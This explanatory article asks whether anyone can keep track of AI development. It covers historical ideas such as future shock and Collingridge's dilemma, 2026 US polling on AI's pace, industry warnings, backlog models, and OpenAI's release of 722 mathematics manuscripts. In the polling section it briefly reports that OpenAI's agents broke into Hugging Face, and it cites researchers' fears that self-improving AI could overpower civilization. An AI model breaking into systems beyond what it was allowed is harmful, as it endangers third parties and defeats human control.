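# Public alarm that AI is developing on too many fronts for anyone to track

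## The worry that AI is developing faster than anyone can follow

Artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing in many companies and countries at once, and people now use it for work as different as mathematics, programming and military intelligence. A common fear is that no person, company or government can follow all of this or foresee what comes next. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of Parliament that Britain's AI Security Institute believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Five months earlier, a United Nations panel had found that policymakers were struggling with the pace (Moon, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, 2026). The political scientist Ian Bremmer writes in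 *How AI is changing what it means to be human* that companies, schools and families are also falling behind. The journalist Alan Rusbridger argues in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* that the technologists do not understand what they are making and that lawmakers understand it even less.

### Four worries in one

People who say that nobody can keep up with AI may mean that it moves too fast, that too much happens at once, that it keeps surprising the experts, or that the people who ought to oversee it cannot see enough of it or do enough about it. These claims are often made together, but one can be true while another is false, and they call for different remedies.

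*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, counts technical progress in months and policy progress in years. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) describe a similar gap for the International AI Safety Report, which they help to lead. They cite a study of the software tasks that the best systems could complete half the time. Between January and August 2025, the length of those tasks, measured by how long they take people, grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours. A report published each January can cover such a change only once it is old. They responded by publishing an update between editions, which suggests that publishing schedules cause part of the problem.

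The number of AI developments is a separate problem from their speed. An office with ten examiners might cope well with one model that changes quickly and badly with fifty that change slowly. Hiring more examiners would help that office more than slowing every model down would.

The pace of AI has surprised even experts. Yoshua Bengio, who has spent his career in the field, told an ITU meeting that in January 2023 he realized AI had gone far beyond his expectations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that researchers who once placed the most extreme danger, a rogue superintelligence, perhaps a decade away now speak of the next few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of a well-known scenario called AI 2027, wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly speed up the building of better ones, seems likely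 in 2027 "after all". This shift is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group is small, its members know one another, and other experts still dispute many of their premises. The revisions also show that forecasting is hard, so the latest forecasts may also be wrong.

Weak oversight would be a problem even if AI stopped advancing. Brianna Rosen, who directs a programme on cyber policy at Oxford and once worked at the White House, complained in Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* that governments can see little of the most advanced systems, including those that companies have not released. She also described bureaucratic inertia and a shortage of technical staff. More staff and better access would help however fast AI develops.

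Rosen's complaint depends on the difference between released and unreleased models, which belongs to a small vocabulary that people who follow AI share.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | One of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date | OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023; newer models have since overtaken it |
| Internal model | A model that its developer uses in-house and has not released | A company's engineers write code with a model that customers cannot yet buy |
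| Open-weight model | A model whose trained parameters, the numbers that training has set, anyone can download and run | A university keeps running its copy after the developer has withdrawn the model |
| Agent | An AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line | Given a faulty program, it opens the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again |
| Compute | The processing power that trains or runs AI models | Thousands of chips in a data center work for weeks to train one model |
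| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models | GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics |

### Complete and adequate tracking

Tracking here means noticing a development, judging what it can do, and telling people who can act on it. Nobody tracks every development in AI or in any other large field.

Researchers were already publishing more than anyone could read in 1970. That year the American writer Alvin Toffler pointed to 15,000 academic journals with perhaps a million significant papers a year, a figure that Gioia repeats in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*. A reader who gave each paper one minute and never slept would get through slightly more than half of them. A specialist concerned with only a hundredth of the total would still have 27 papers to read every day. Andrew Askland made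 a similar point in his introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Enlightenment scholars could hope that a good encyclopedia would hold what people knew, but Askland thought a better picture now was an enormous, always growing Wikipedia whose links nobody can fully specify. Nobody can follow everything in AI, but the same was true of science long before anyone worried about AI, so it is not by itself a reason for alarm.

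Tracking AI adequately requires only noticing the important developments early enough to respond. A health ministry doesn't need to read every paper on viruses, as long as it hears of an outbreak while quarantine can still work. Whether anyone can do the equivalent for AI is an open question that evidence can help answer.

Adequate tracking is still demanding, because someone has to decide what matters before its effects are clear. Askland thought it would be imprudent to avoid this problem by having the law ignore a technology until its impact crossed some threshold. Until then, lawyers would deal only with familiar matters such as contracts, patents and the consent of research subjects. He argued that lawyers who follow a technology from its early stages find the later stages easier to learn, while those who start just before its launch may delay it needlessly. By then, other systems may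 also depend on the technology, making it difficult or impossible to change. He conceded that rules written for older technologies may be poor guides for shaping new ones. His case for early attention is persuasive, but it supports moving the threshold, not removing it. For AI, the obvious threshold is a model's public release, which would miss the internal models that worry Rosen.

### Older versions of the worry

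Toffler gave the worry its most popular form. According to Kirkus Reviews, he coined the phrase "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article toIdentify the stress of "too much change in too short a time". In *Future Shock* (1970), he based the idea on culture shock, which travelers experience when they lose the cues that tell people how to behave. In a strange country, a yes may mean no, and a fixed price may be open to haggling. Travelers can escape this by going home, but people whose own society changes just as much cannot. Toffler expected millions of people to become disoriented and less able to deal rationally with their surroundings.

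Toffler's claim was about people's minds, and he called the condition a disease while admitting that no medical index listed it. His opening chapter relies heavily on eminent people's statements about how large the change was, which are poor evidence that it made anyone ill. Gioia adds that Toffler focused on technology when the great disruptions of the 1960s had come from people. Toffler's observation that adapting takes time holds up best, but it is much less relevant to whether a competent institution could monitor AI than to how the public copes with it.

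David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society, set out two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. His "dilemma of control" is that the two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young, people can change it but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

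*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the car's design and use, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. By the time the harms were obvious, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that control also faces political resistance from groups that gather around a technology and have an interest in its survival.

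Collingridge's dilemma also applies to slow technologies, such as the car, which took decades to transform cities. His remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they prove wrong. Croy objected that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some idea of the errors to come. A developer in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have estimated the cost of equipment to monitor it. Croy thought that foresight comes in degrees, since people could predict far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the car in 1908. Genus and Stirling see a role for partial foresight in Collingridge's work too, because knowledge of similar past decisions may help people avoid a big mistake with a technology they do not yet understand. If that is right, early tracking is worth paying for even when it gives only a rough idea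 of what is coming.

In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that technology was accelerating while the law, if anything, was slowing down, with legislatures in gridlock and courts taking years. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight. This tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it is called the "pacing problem". It differs from Collingridge's concern that nobody knows a new technology's effects, because specialists may understand the effects well even when the law hasn't kept up.

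One of Marchant's examples, which Askland summarizes, shows that better tracking can do little for a badly designed rule. The US Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to an existing ozone standard and made no allowance for that standard to change, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review it periodically. Marchant's suggestions therefore include faster rule-making, compulsory reviews and sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it.

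The best-known statement about AI in particular is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. On 22 March 2023, the institute called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It lists 31,810 signatures. The signatories described a race to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control".

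The claim that developers cannot "understand, predict, or reliably control" their own AI systems goes further than the older arguments. The makers of the 1908 car could not foresee suburbs and smog, but they knew how an engine worked. If the makers of an AI system lack that kind of knowledge, an outsider cannot catch up just by reading their papers or hiring their staff, and somebody has to test the finished system to learn what it does. The letter cites research for the risks of AI but none for this claim, which also groups together three abilities that a developer may have to very different degrees. The signatories still asked governments to track highly capable systems and large concentrations of compute, and to support independent auditing. An official can count chips, or record which models a company has trained, without understanding how those models work.

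### From a development to a response

Tracking AI development is useful only if people notice a new development, measure what it can do, and report the finding to someone who has the power to respond and does so. Failure at any of these steps is enough to prevent a useful response.

Each step also takes time, and the delays add up. Let *n*, *m*, *p* and *a* stand for the time needed to notice, measure, pass on and act, and let *t* be the time from the development until its effects become too costly to undo. Tracking is adequate when

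*n* + *m* + *p* + *a* ≤ *t*

Faster AI development shortens *t*, and the slow institutions that Marchant described lengthen *a*. A model kept inside a company can make *n* very long for everyone outside it. People can also fail to notice developments that are public. Bengio and colleagues remark that abilities that would have startled people a year earlier are soon treated as footnotes in product updates.

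In November 2026, four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported on 11 weeks they had spent inside the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Outsiders could not have seen this for themselves. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish called proprietary and potentially useful to competitors, so readers outside the company could not check the estimate. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The findings also came out in a week when the US midterm elections dominated the news. Anthropic had chosen to let METR in. State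 legislatures, Congress and the White House are still working out requirements for independent audits, and until those take effect each company decides how much outsiders may see.

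## What the public and AI insiders say about the pace

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In at least six polls between January and September 2026, the share who said so ranged from 57% to 71%.

The latest of these polls, by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC (AP-NORC), found that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding that view (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Pew Research Center found 63% in February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Fox News (2026) polled only registered voters, in January, and found 60%. The highest figure, 71%, came from The Economist/YouGov (2026) in early May. Three weeks later, a differently worded question from the same pollsters got 65% (The Economist/YouGov, 2026).

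In the table, quotation marks show a pollster's exact words. The other questions are paraphrases.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | People asked | Question | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the United States moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 60% | About 30% | 6% | Not reported |
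| Gottfried and colleagues, for Pew | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| The Economist/YouGov, first poll | 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens | "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" | 71% | 27% | 2% | Not offered |
| The Economist/YouGov, second poll | 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens | "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
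| Labow, for AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the United States developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not reported |

### How the question changes the answer

The two YouGov polls are the best guide to how much the form of the question matters, because the same firm ran both within a month. In the first, people had to choose one of three answers. In the second, they could also say "don't know", and 12% did. The share for "too fast" was six points lower in the second poll, "right pace" five points lower and "too slowly" one point lower. "Right pace" lost nearly a fifth of its share, and "too fast" about a twelfth. Some people with no opinion had probably chosen "right pace" in the first poll because it committed them to the least. This is a guess, though, because the question had also changed and each poll has a margin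 of error of 3.5 points.

Some of the polls are closer together when the undecided are left out. Among people who gave a view, 75% in Pew's survey, 71% in YouGov's first poll and 74% in its second thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC's 64% is low by comparison. Almost everyone in that poll gave a view, so its figure is better compared with Pew's 75% than with Pew's 63%, which includes the undecided.

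Alarm didn't necessarily fall between February and September, because the polls differed in wording and method. AP-NORC and Fox News asked about AI in the United States, and only those two found more than 2% of people calling its development too slow. Naming the country may have made some people think of competition with China. Fox also used live telephone interviews for most of its sample, while YouGov polls online.

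Wording can't explain all the differences between polls. In January, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 8,559 people on web panels a question almost identical to YouGov's first one, and only 57% chose "too fast". A majority gives that answer whatever the wording, but a difference of five or ten points between two pollsters means very little.

The gap between the parties varies more than the overall share does. In YouGov's first poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said "too fast" (YouGov, 2026). In its second, 71% and 66% did (YouGov, 2026). By September, AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points. President Donald Trump had meanwhile argued against slowing AI down, saying it would give China an advantage, and he may have persuaded some Republicans. AP-NORC's question also mentioned the United States, which could have had a similar effect.

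Blue Rose also asked people how much various issues mattered to them. AI had risen more in a year than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39, so people who tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast may not think about it often.

### Concern rose in 2023 and then levelled off

Pew has the longest series of answers, though its question is about AI in daily life and doesn't mention speed. In 2021, 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. By June 2026 the share was 52%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Those two figures suggest a steady climb, but the yearly results that Pew Research Center (2026) published look quite different:

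| Survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (slightly different wording) | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase came in less than eight months, just after ChatGPT's release. AI systems improved greatly over the next three years, but the national figure barely moved, so people are not reacting to the measured pace of progress.

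Adults under 30 are the exception. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. They had been much less worried than people over 65 and are now almost level with them. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes became less positive this year, most of all among young adults, but that they had improved over the previous two years. Pew found no such improvement, so the two surveys agree only about the most recent change.

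Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked, according to Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) put median concern across all 25 countries at 34%, with South Korea lowest at 16%. These results don't settle how people elsewhere feel about the pace, because someone can be excited about AI and still think it is moving too fast.

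AI experts were also more hopeful than the public when Pew last compared the two. In 2024, Pew surveyed about a thousand experts working in the United States for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public, and 39% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 64% of the public. Those answers are two years old, which is a long time in this field, and many of the experts earned their living from AI.

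### Pollsters rarely ask whether anyone can keep up

Thinking that AI moves too fast is different from thinking that nobody can follow it. A person might understand AI very well and dislike where it is heading, or have lost track of it years ago and not mind. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, worries that AI will make people lazy and weaken their personal connections, but "the speed doesn't really bother me", she told the Associated Press (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times).

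Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains the closest question to one about keeping up. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults how the pace of AI development compared with what they had expected. It was faster for 51%, about the same for 38% and slower for 8%, so for 46% it was no faster than expected. A month earlier, Pew found that 63% think AI is developing too fast. If the two samples are alike, at least 9% think the pace is too fast even though it has not exceeded their expectations.

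Quinnipiac's question is a limited measure of whether anyone can keep track of AI. People are bad at remembering what they used to expect, and many probably never had any expectations. The question also covers only the respondent's own experience, and a retired teacher may be astonished by AI while a government laboratory follows it closely.

News coverage can overstate the evidence. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* described the first YouGov poll as showing that Americans doubt whether governments, regulators and society can keep pace. The poll's AI questions covered the speed of development, whether everyone would gain economically, jobs in respondents' families, and optimism about the long term, but not whether anyone could keep pace.

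Pollsters often ask whether people trust the institutions that would have to keep up with AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten were not confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In Quinnipiac's poll, 76% thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI, and 74% wanted the government to do more to regulate it. Fox News has found similarly low confidence in federal regulation since 2023, so the distrust predates the events of the past year.

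Public distrust of government on AI is hard to interpret, because people may think a government is unable to follow AI or unwilling to restrain it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that the president was letting companies "do whatever they want", a complaint that better information would not resolve. Nobody knows how many Americans believe that AI has become impossible to track, though a pollster could find out with a single question.

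### Jobs, control and everyday use

Jobs are the most common worry. In June 2026 Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to leave fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. Quinnipiac recorded a sharper rise, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. CBS News (2026) got 65% in May. The polls got similar results even though their questions gave people quite different choices, which makes these results more convincing than the figures on pace.

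People are much less worried about their own jobs. Only 30% of employed adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, though that was up from 21% a year earlier. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who is worried, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate at all hours.

Worry about jobs is closely linked to pessimism about AI in general, but it explains views on speed less well. In YouGov's first poll, 74% of people who were very worried about their family's jobs were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 35% of those who were not worried at all. Adults under 30 were more likely than older people to worry about their jobs, yet 64% of them thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of people aged 65 and over. Older people may have concerns other than work, such as the difficulty of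 learning new tools, but YouGov didn't ask for reasons.

Loss of control is the other large theme. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and Republicans and Democrats largely agreed. The interviews took place two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Without an earlier result on the same question, nobody can tell whether the break-in changed people's views.

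Agreement that humans should stay in control doesn't mean that most people expect a catastrophe. In YouGov's second poll, 22% agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, half disagreed and 28% were not sure. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried about people using the models to harm one another.

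People in the CBS News survey wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it altogether. They also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and they hoped for medical and scientific discoveries. These wishes conflict unless China slows down too or the United States can get ahead without hurrying. When Fox News made voters choose in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development to rapid advances that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. Few people face that choice outside a survey, and politicians could draw very different conclusions depending on which poll they read.

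Using AI does not seem to reassure people. According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, while concern did not change. Part of the rise in use may come from a change in how Pew asked about it. But Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a similar increase in the share of adults who had ever tried one of the main AI tools, from 50% to 72%. Stewart uses AI to write assignments and is deeply worried about what it will do to children.

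Most people have little personal experience of harm or benefit from AI. In Fox News's January poll, 53% of voters had noticed little difference in their lives from AI, 26% thought it had helped them and 20% thought it had harmed them. Yet 60% of the same voters thought its use was spreading too fast. Many of them must be judging by what they have heard or expect.

### Alarm inside the industry

Some of what the public has heard about the pace of AI comes from the people who build it. By the autumn of 2026, the leaders of several frontier companies were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for one in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work within AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic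 committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The evaluators would make AI easier to monitor but would not by themselves slow its development, and a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to its competitors.

Trump's objection applies the same reasoning to countries. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, the United States gives up its lead and the technology arrives anyway. This argument doesn't address whether anyone can keep track of AI development, so a person could accept it fully and still want far more monitoring.

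The starkest warnings came in November, when Mother Jones collected several from people who work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that disaster was six months away, meaning an event that killed very large numbers of people or the overthrow of the government. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. If AI systems did go through a cycle of improving one another, she expected that they could very easily overpower human civilization.

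Both statements are more guarded than they first sound. A "reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%, and "naively" signals that the calculation leaves things out. Even most people who fear such outcomes think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. But some observers who used to be more skeptical have partly changed their minds.

Much of the new alarm followed METR's assessment of Anthropic, though one skeptic replied that the published version "is missing too much". Soon afterwards, OpenAI released research on its own models. Using a similar measure, it reached a different answer from METR's, finding only a small increase in the rate of progress. Even so, OpenAI's staff valued AI's help, and many of them were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day.

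Other critics accept that AI is powerful but doubt that its progress will accelerate out of control. Recent gains have depended on huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue. Most measurements come from simulated tests, and the effects are sometimes harder to find in data on real work. AI systems could also become much better at AI research without causing exponential growth, if something else limits the research. These are good reasons to doubt a date such as 2027, but they are less useful to an official who has to prepare whether or not progress accelerates that way.

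### Is this another technology panic?

People have been frightened of new technologies before. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben described how such fears recur. When a technology such as radio or the smartphone spreads, adults begin to fear for the young, and politicians turn to researchers for answers. The researchers have no theory left over from the last technology, so they start from the beginning, and another technology arrives before they have finished.

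Some of the polling on AI fits this account. Concern jumped when a new product became famous, but after that it had little to do with what the technology could do. The worries about laziness and weaker personal ties resemble earlier criticisms of television.

Unfamiliarity doesn't appear to be the main cause of public concern, since concern doesn't seem to fall as people get to know AI. The experts Pew surveyed in 2024 were more hopeful than the public, as one would expect if familiarity calmed people, but many of them were paid to work on AI. Among the public, young adults use chatbots the most, and they are the group whose concern has kept rising. In Quinnipiac's poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. People tend to overrate their own knowledge, but if they mainly feared the unknown,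 those who claimed to know the most should still have been less concerned.

Orben's argument also gives skeptics limited support. She criticized research that starts over with each new technology and so delays useful policy, but she did not show that every past worry was baseless. The researchers she describes keep finishing too late, so the pacing problem affects universities as well as legislatures.

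People who reject the charge of panic usually reply that this time the developers share the worry. That carries some weight, because developers can see internal models that nobody else can, and few manufacturers ask for their own industry to slow down. But they also have an interest in raising the alarm. Warning that a product may become dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and rules that bind the whole industry may suit whichever company is ahead. The evidence from inside the companies is also mixed, since METR found a much larger speed-up at Anthropic than OpenAI found in its own work.

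Developers' alarm is therefore a good reason to look inside the companies, but it is weaker evidence than a direct look would provide. Cotra, who is among the most alarmed, wants "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", which is much the same thing that skeptics who found METR's report too thin want.

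## How many developments run at once, and what that does to checking

The evidence that Cotra and the skeptics want takes time to check, and people make new claims about AI every day. The number of claims depends on what one counts.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* listed 58 "notable" models from the United States, China and Europe in 2024. The research group Epoch AI gives this label to models that advanced the field, attracted many citations or mattered in some other way. The report also counted about 242,000 AI papers from 2023, or more than 660 a day. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, passed a million models in September 2024 and has grown a good deal since. Following every upload would therefore have meant tracking about 17,000 times as many models as following only the notable ones.

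Most uploads to Hugging Face are variants of other models. A developer takes an open-weight model, compresses it to run on a laptop or trains it a little further on legal documents, and uploads the result as a new model. Someone who has tested the original already knows most of what a compressed copy can do. Further training can remove a model's safeguards, so the variants aren't all harmless, but evaluators don't need to test a million uploads separately. Most papers also change little outside their specialty, and a few companies build nearly all the frontier models.

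The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one score for each model, changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026. The median leader held the top score for about seven weeks, so an evaluator who needs two months to examine the best model will usually publish after another has overtaken it. That is less of a problem than it sounds, because a new leader may be only slightly better than the old one, and the lead keeps passing among the same few companies.

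Counts of released models can also be too low. One of the largest bodies of AI work in 2026 came from a model that OpenAI had not released, so no such count would include it.

### Ten days in September 2026

The last ten days of September show how many kinds of development can overlap. The table draws on the Associated Press, Reuters reports including *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), and 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the dates of two of the company's announcements.

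| Date | Companies | Governments and regulators | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna | | Reuters, OpenAI |
| 23 September | OpenAI publishes MentalHealthBench | The UN Security Council hears from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI, Associated Press |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | The United States announces a channel with China for AI incidents | Associated Press, Reuters |
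| 28 September | News emerges that OpenAI has shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | | Reuters |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on AI safety | President Trump signs the same accord | Associated Press |
| 30 September | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission investigation of AI companies | Reuters, 9to5Google |

These events called for different skills. Engineers had to test the new models, a lawyer had to read the accord, and someone had to ask OpenAI why it stopped training. A ministry with good engineers but no lawyer could have tested the models and fallen behind on the accord.

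Meanwhile, the public could not see some important work. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists manuscripts dated 23 September, including a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in computer science. The public saw them on 6 October. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had until then said only that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, without naming them.

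### How a backlog grows

When claims arrive faster than people can check them, the backlog grows and each new claim waits longer. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 claims a month need checking and an office can check 40. The backlog grows by ten a month and reaches 120 after a year. If the office checks claims in order of arrival, a claim that arrives then waits three months, and one that arrives after two years waits six.

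Even with enough staff on average, the office can fall behind when claims arrive together. If 480 claims arrive evenly over a year, it checks each one within about a month. If all 480 arrive in January, it doesn't reach the last of them until December.

Claims that arrive together can also depend on one another. When they come in sequence, a checker can settle the first before starting on a second that builds on it. When they come together, the checker can establish only that the second is right if the first is. Among *n* claims, the number of pairs that could interact in this way is

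*n*(*n* − 1)/2

Ten claims make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Fewer pairs than this need checking, because the claims in most pairs are unrelated, but someone has to find out which ones are related.

Sorting claims by importance before checking them can greatly reduce the number of important claims left unchecked, even if it lengthens the backlog. If five of the 50 monthly claims are important, an office that checks claims in order of arrival would have about 12 important ones among the 120 waiting at the end of the year. Suppose instead that the office sorts first and recognizes four of the five important claims each month. If sorting takes as much time as five checks, the office can check only 35 claims a month. The backlog would rise to 180, but only about four of those claims would be important.

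The size of a backlog is therefore a poor measure of whether tracking is adequate. The result depends on the office recognizing most of the important claims at a glance, which is hardest when the kind of claim is new. If it could recognize only one in five, sorting would leave about 15 important claims waiting, more than before.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, most of them produced by an internal model, leaving mathematicians with a backlog. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company grouped the manuscripts into "families", each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The number of separate advances is therefore much closer to 372 than to 722. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and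 to have solved special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

Many manuscripts came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but published accounts differ on how many. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported Lean code for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), relaying The Verge, gave OpenAI's figure of 300 results from 719 manuscripts, or 42%. Both can be right, since the first figure is for problems and the second is for manuscripts, and a problem may have several manuscripts. By the first count, 245 problems had no machine-checked proof.

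Errors were found within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one had undermined two others that relied on it, and it revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts instead. If OpenAI is right, the quick correction is little evidence of how well outsiders were keeping up with the papers.

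Outsiders have checked the rest piecemeal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, which ran to about 40 pages, overwhelming. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague could not follow the paper on one of his favorite problems. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

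OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. On 29 November, Infobae still gave the share as about 42%, though it may have been repeating October's count.

Mathematicians had coped much better with smaller releases. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a well-known list. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, replied at once that the model had only found existing solutions he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. Early in 2026, mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems in an experiment called First Proof, and Scientific American expected experts to need days to vet the answers. One person could correct the GPT-5 claim and a few could vet the First Proof answers, but no small group has the expertise to judge 372 problems from every part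 of mathematics.

The manuscripts also depend on one another, as claims in the backlog model can. One 62-page manuscript would settle whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, it relies on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed. If each of the three had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole argument would have about a 73% chance of being right.

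Sorting the papers was much quicker than checking them. By 7 October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* had arranged 188 of them by topic and marked the families that had Lean proofs. One of the most striking results rules out part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis could fail. Its formal statement is only nine lines long, and someone outside OpenAI soon repeated the computer check. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have done some sorting itself and announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have given mathematicians a shorter list to start with and reduced the risk of building on errors.

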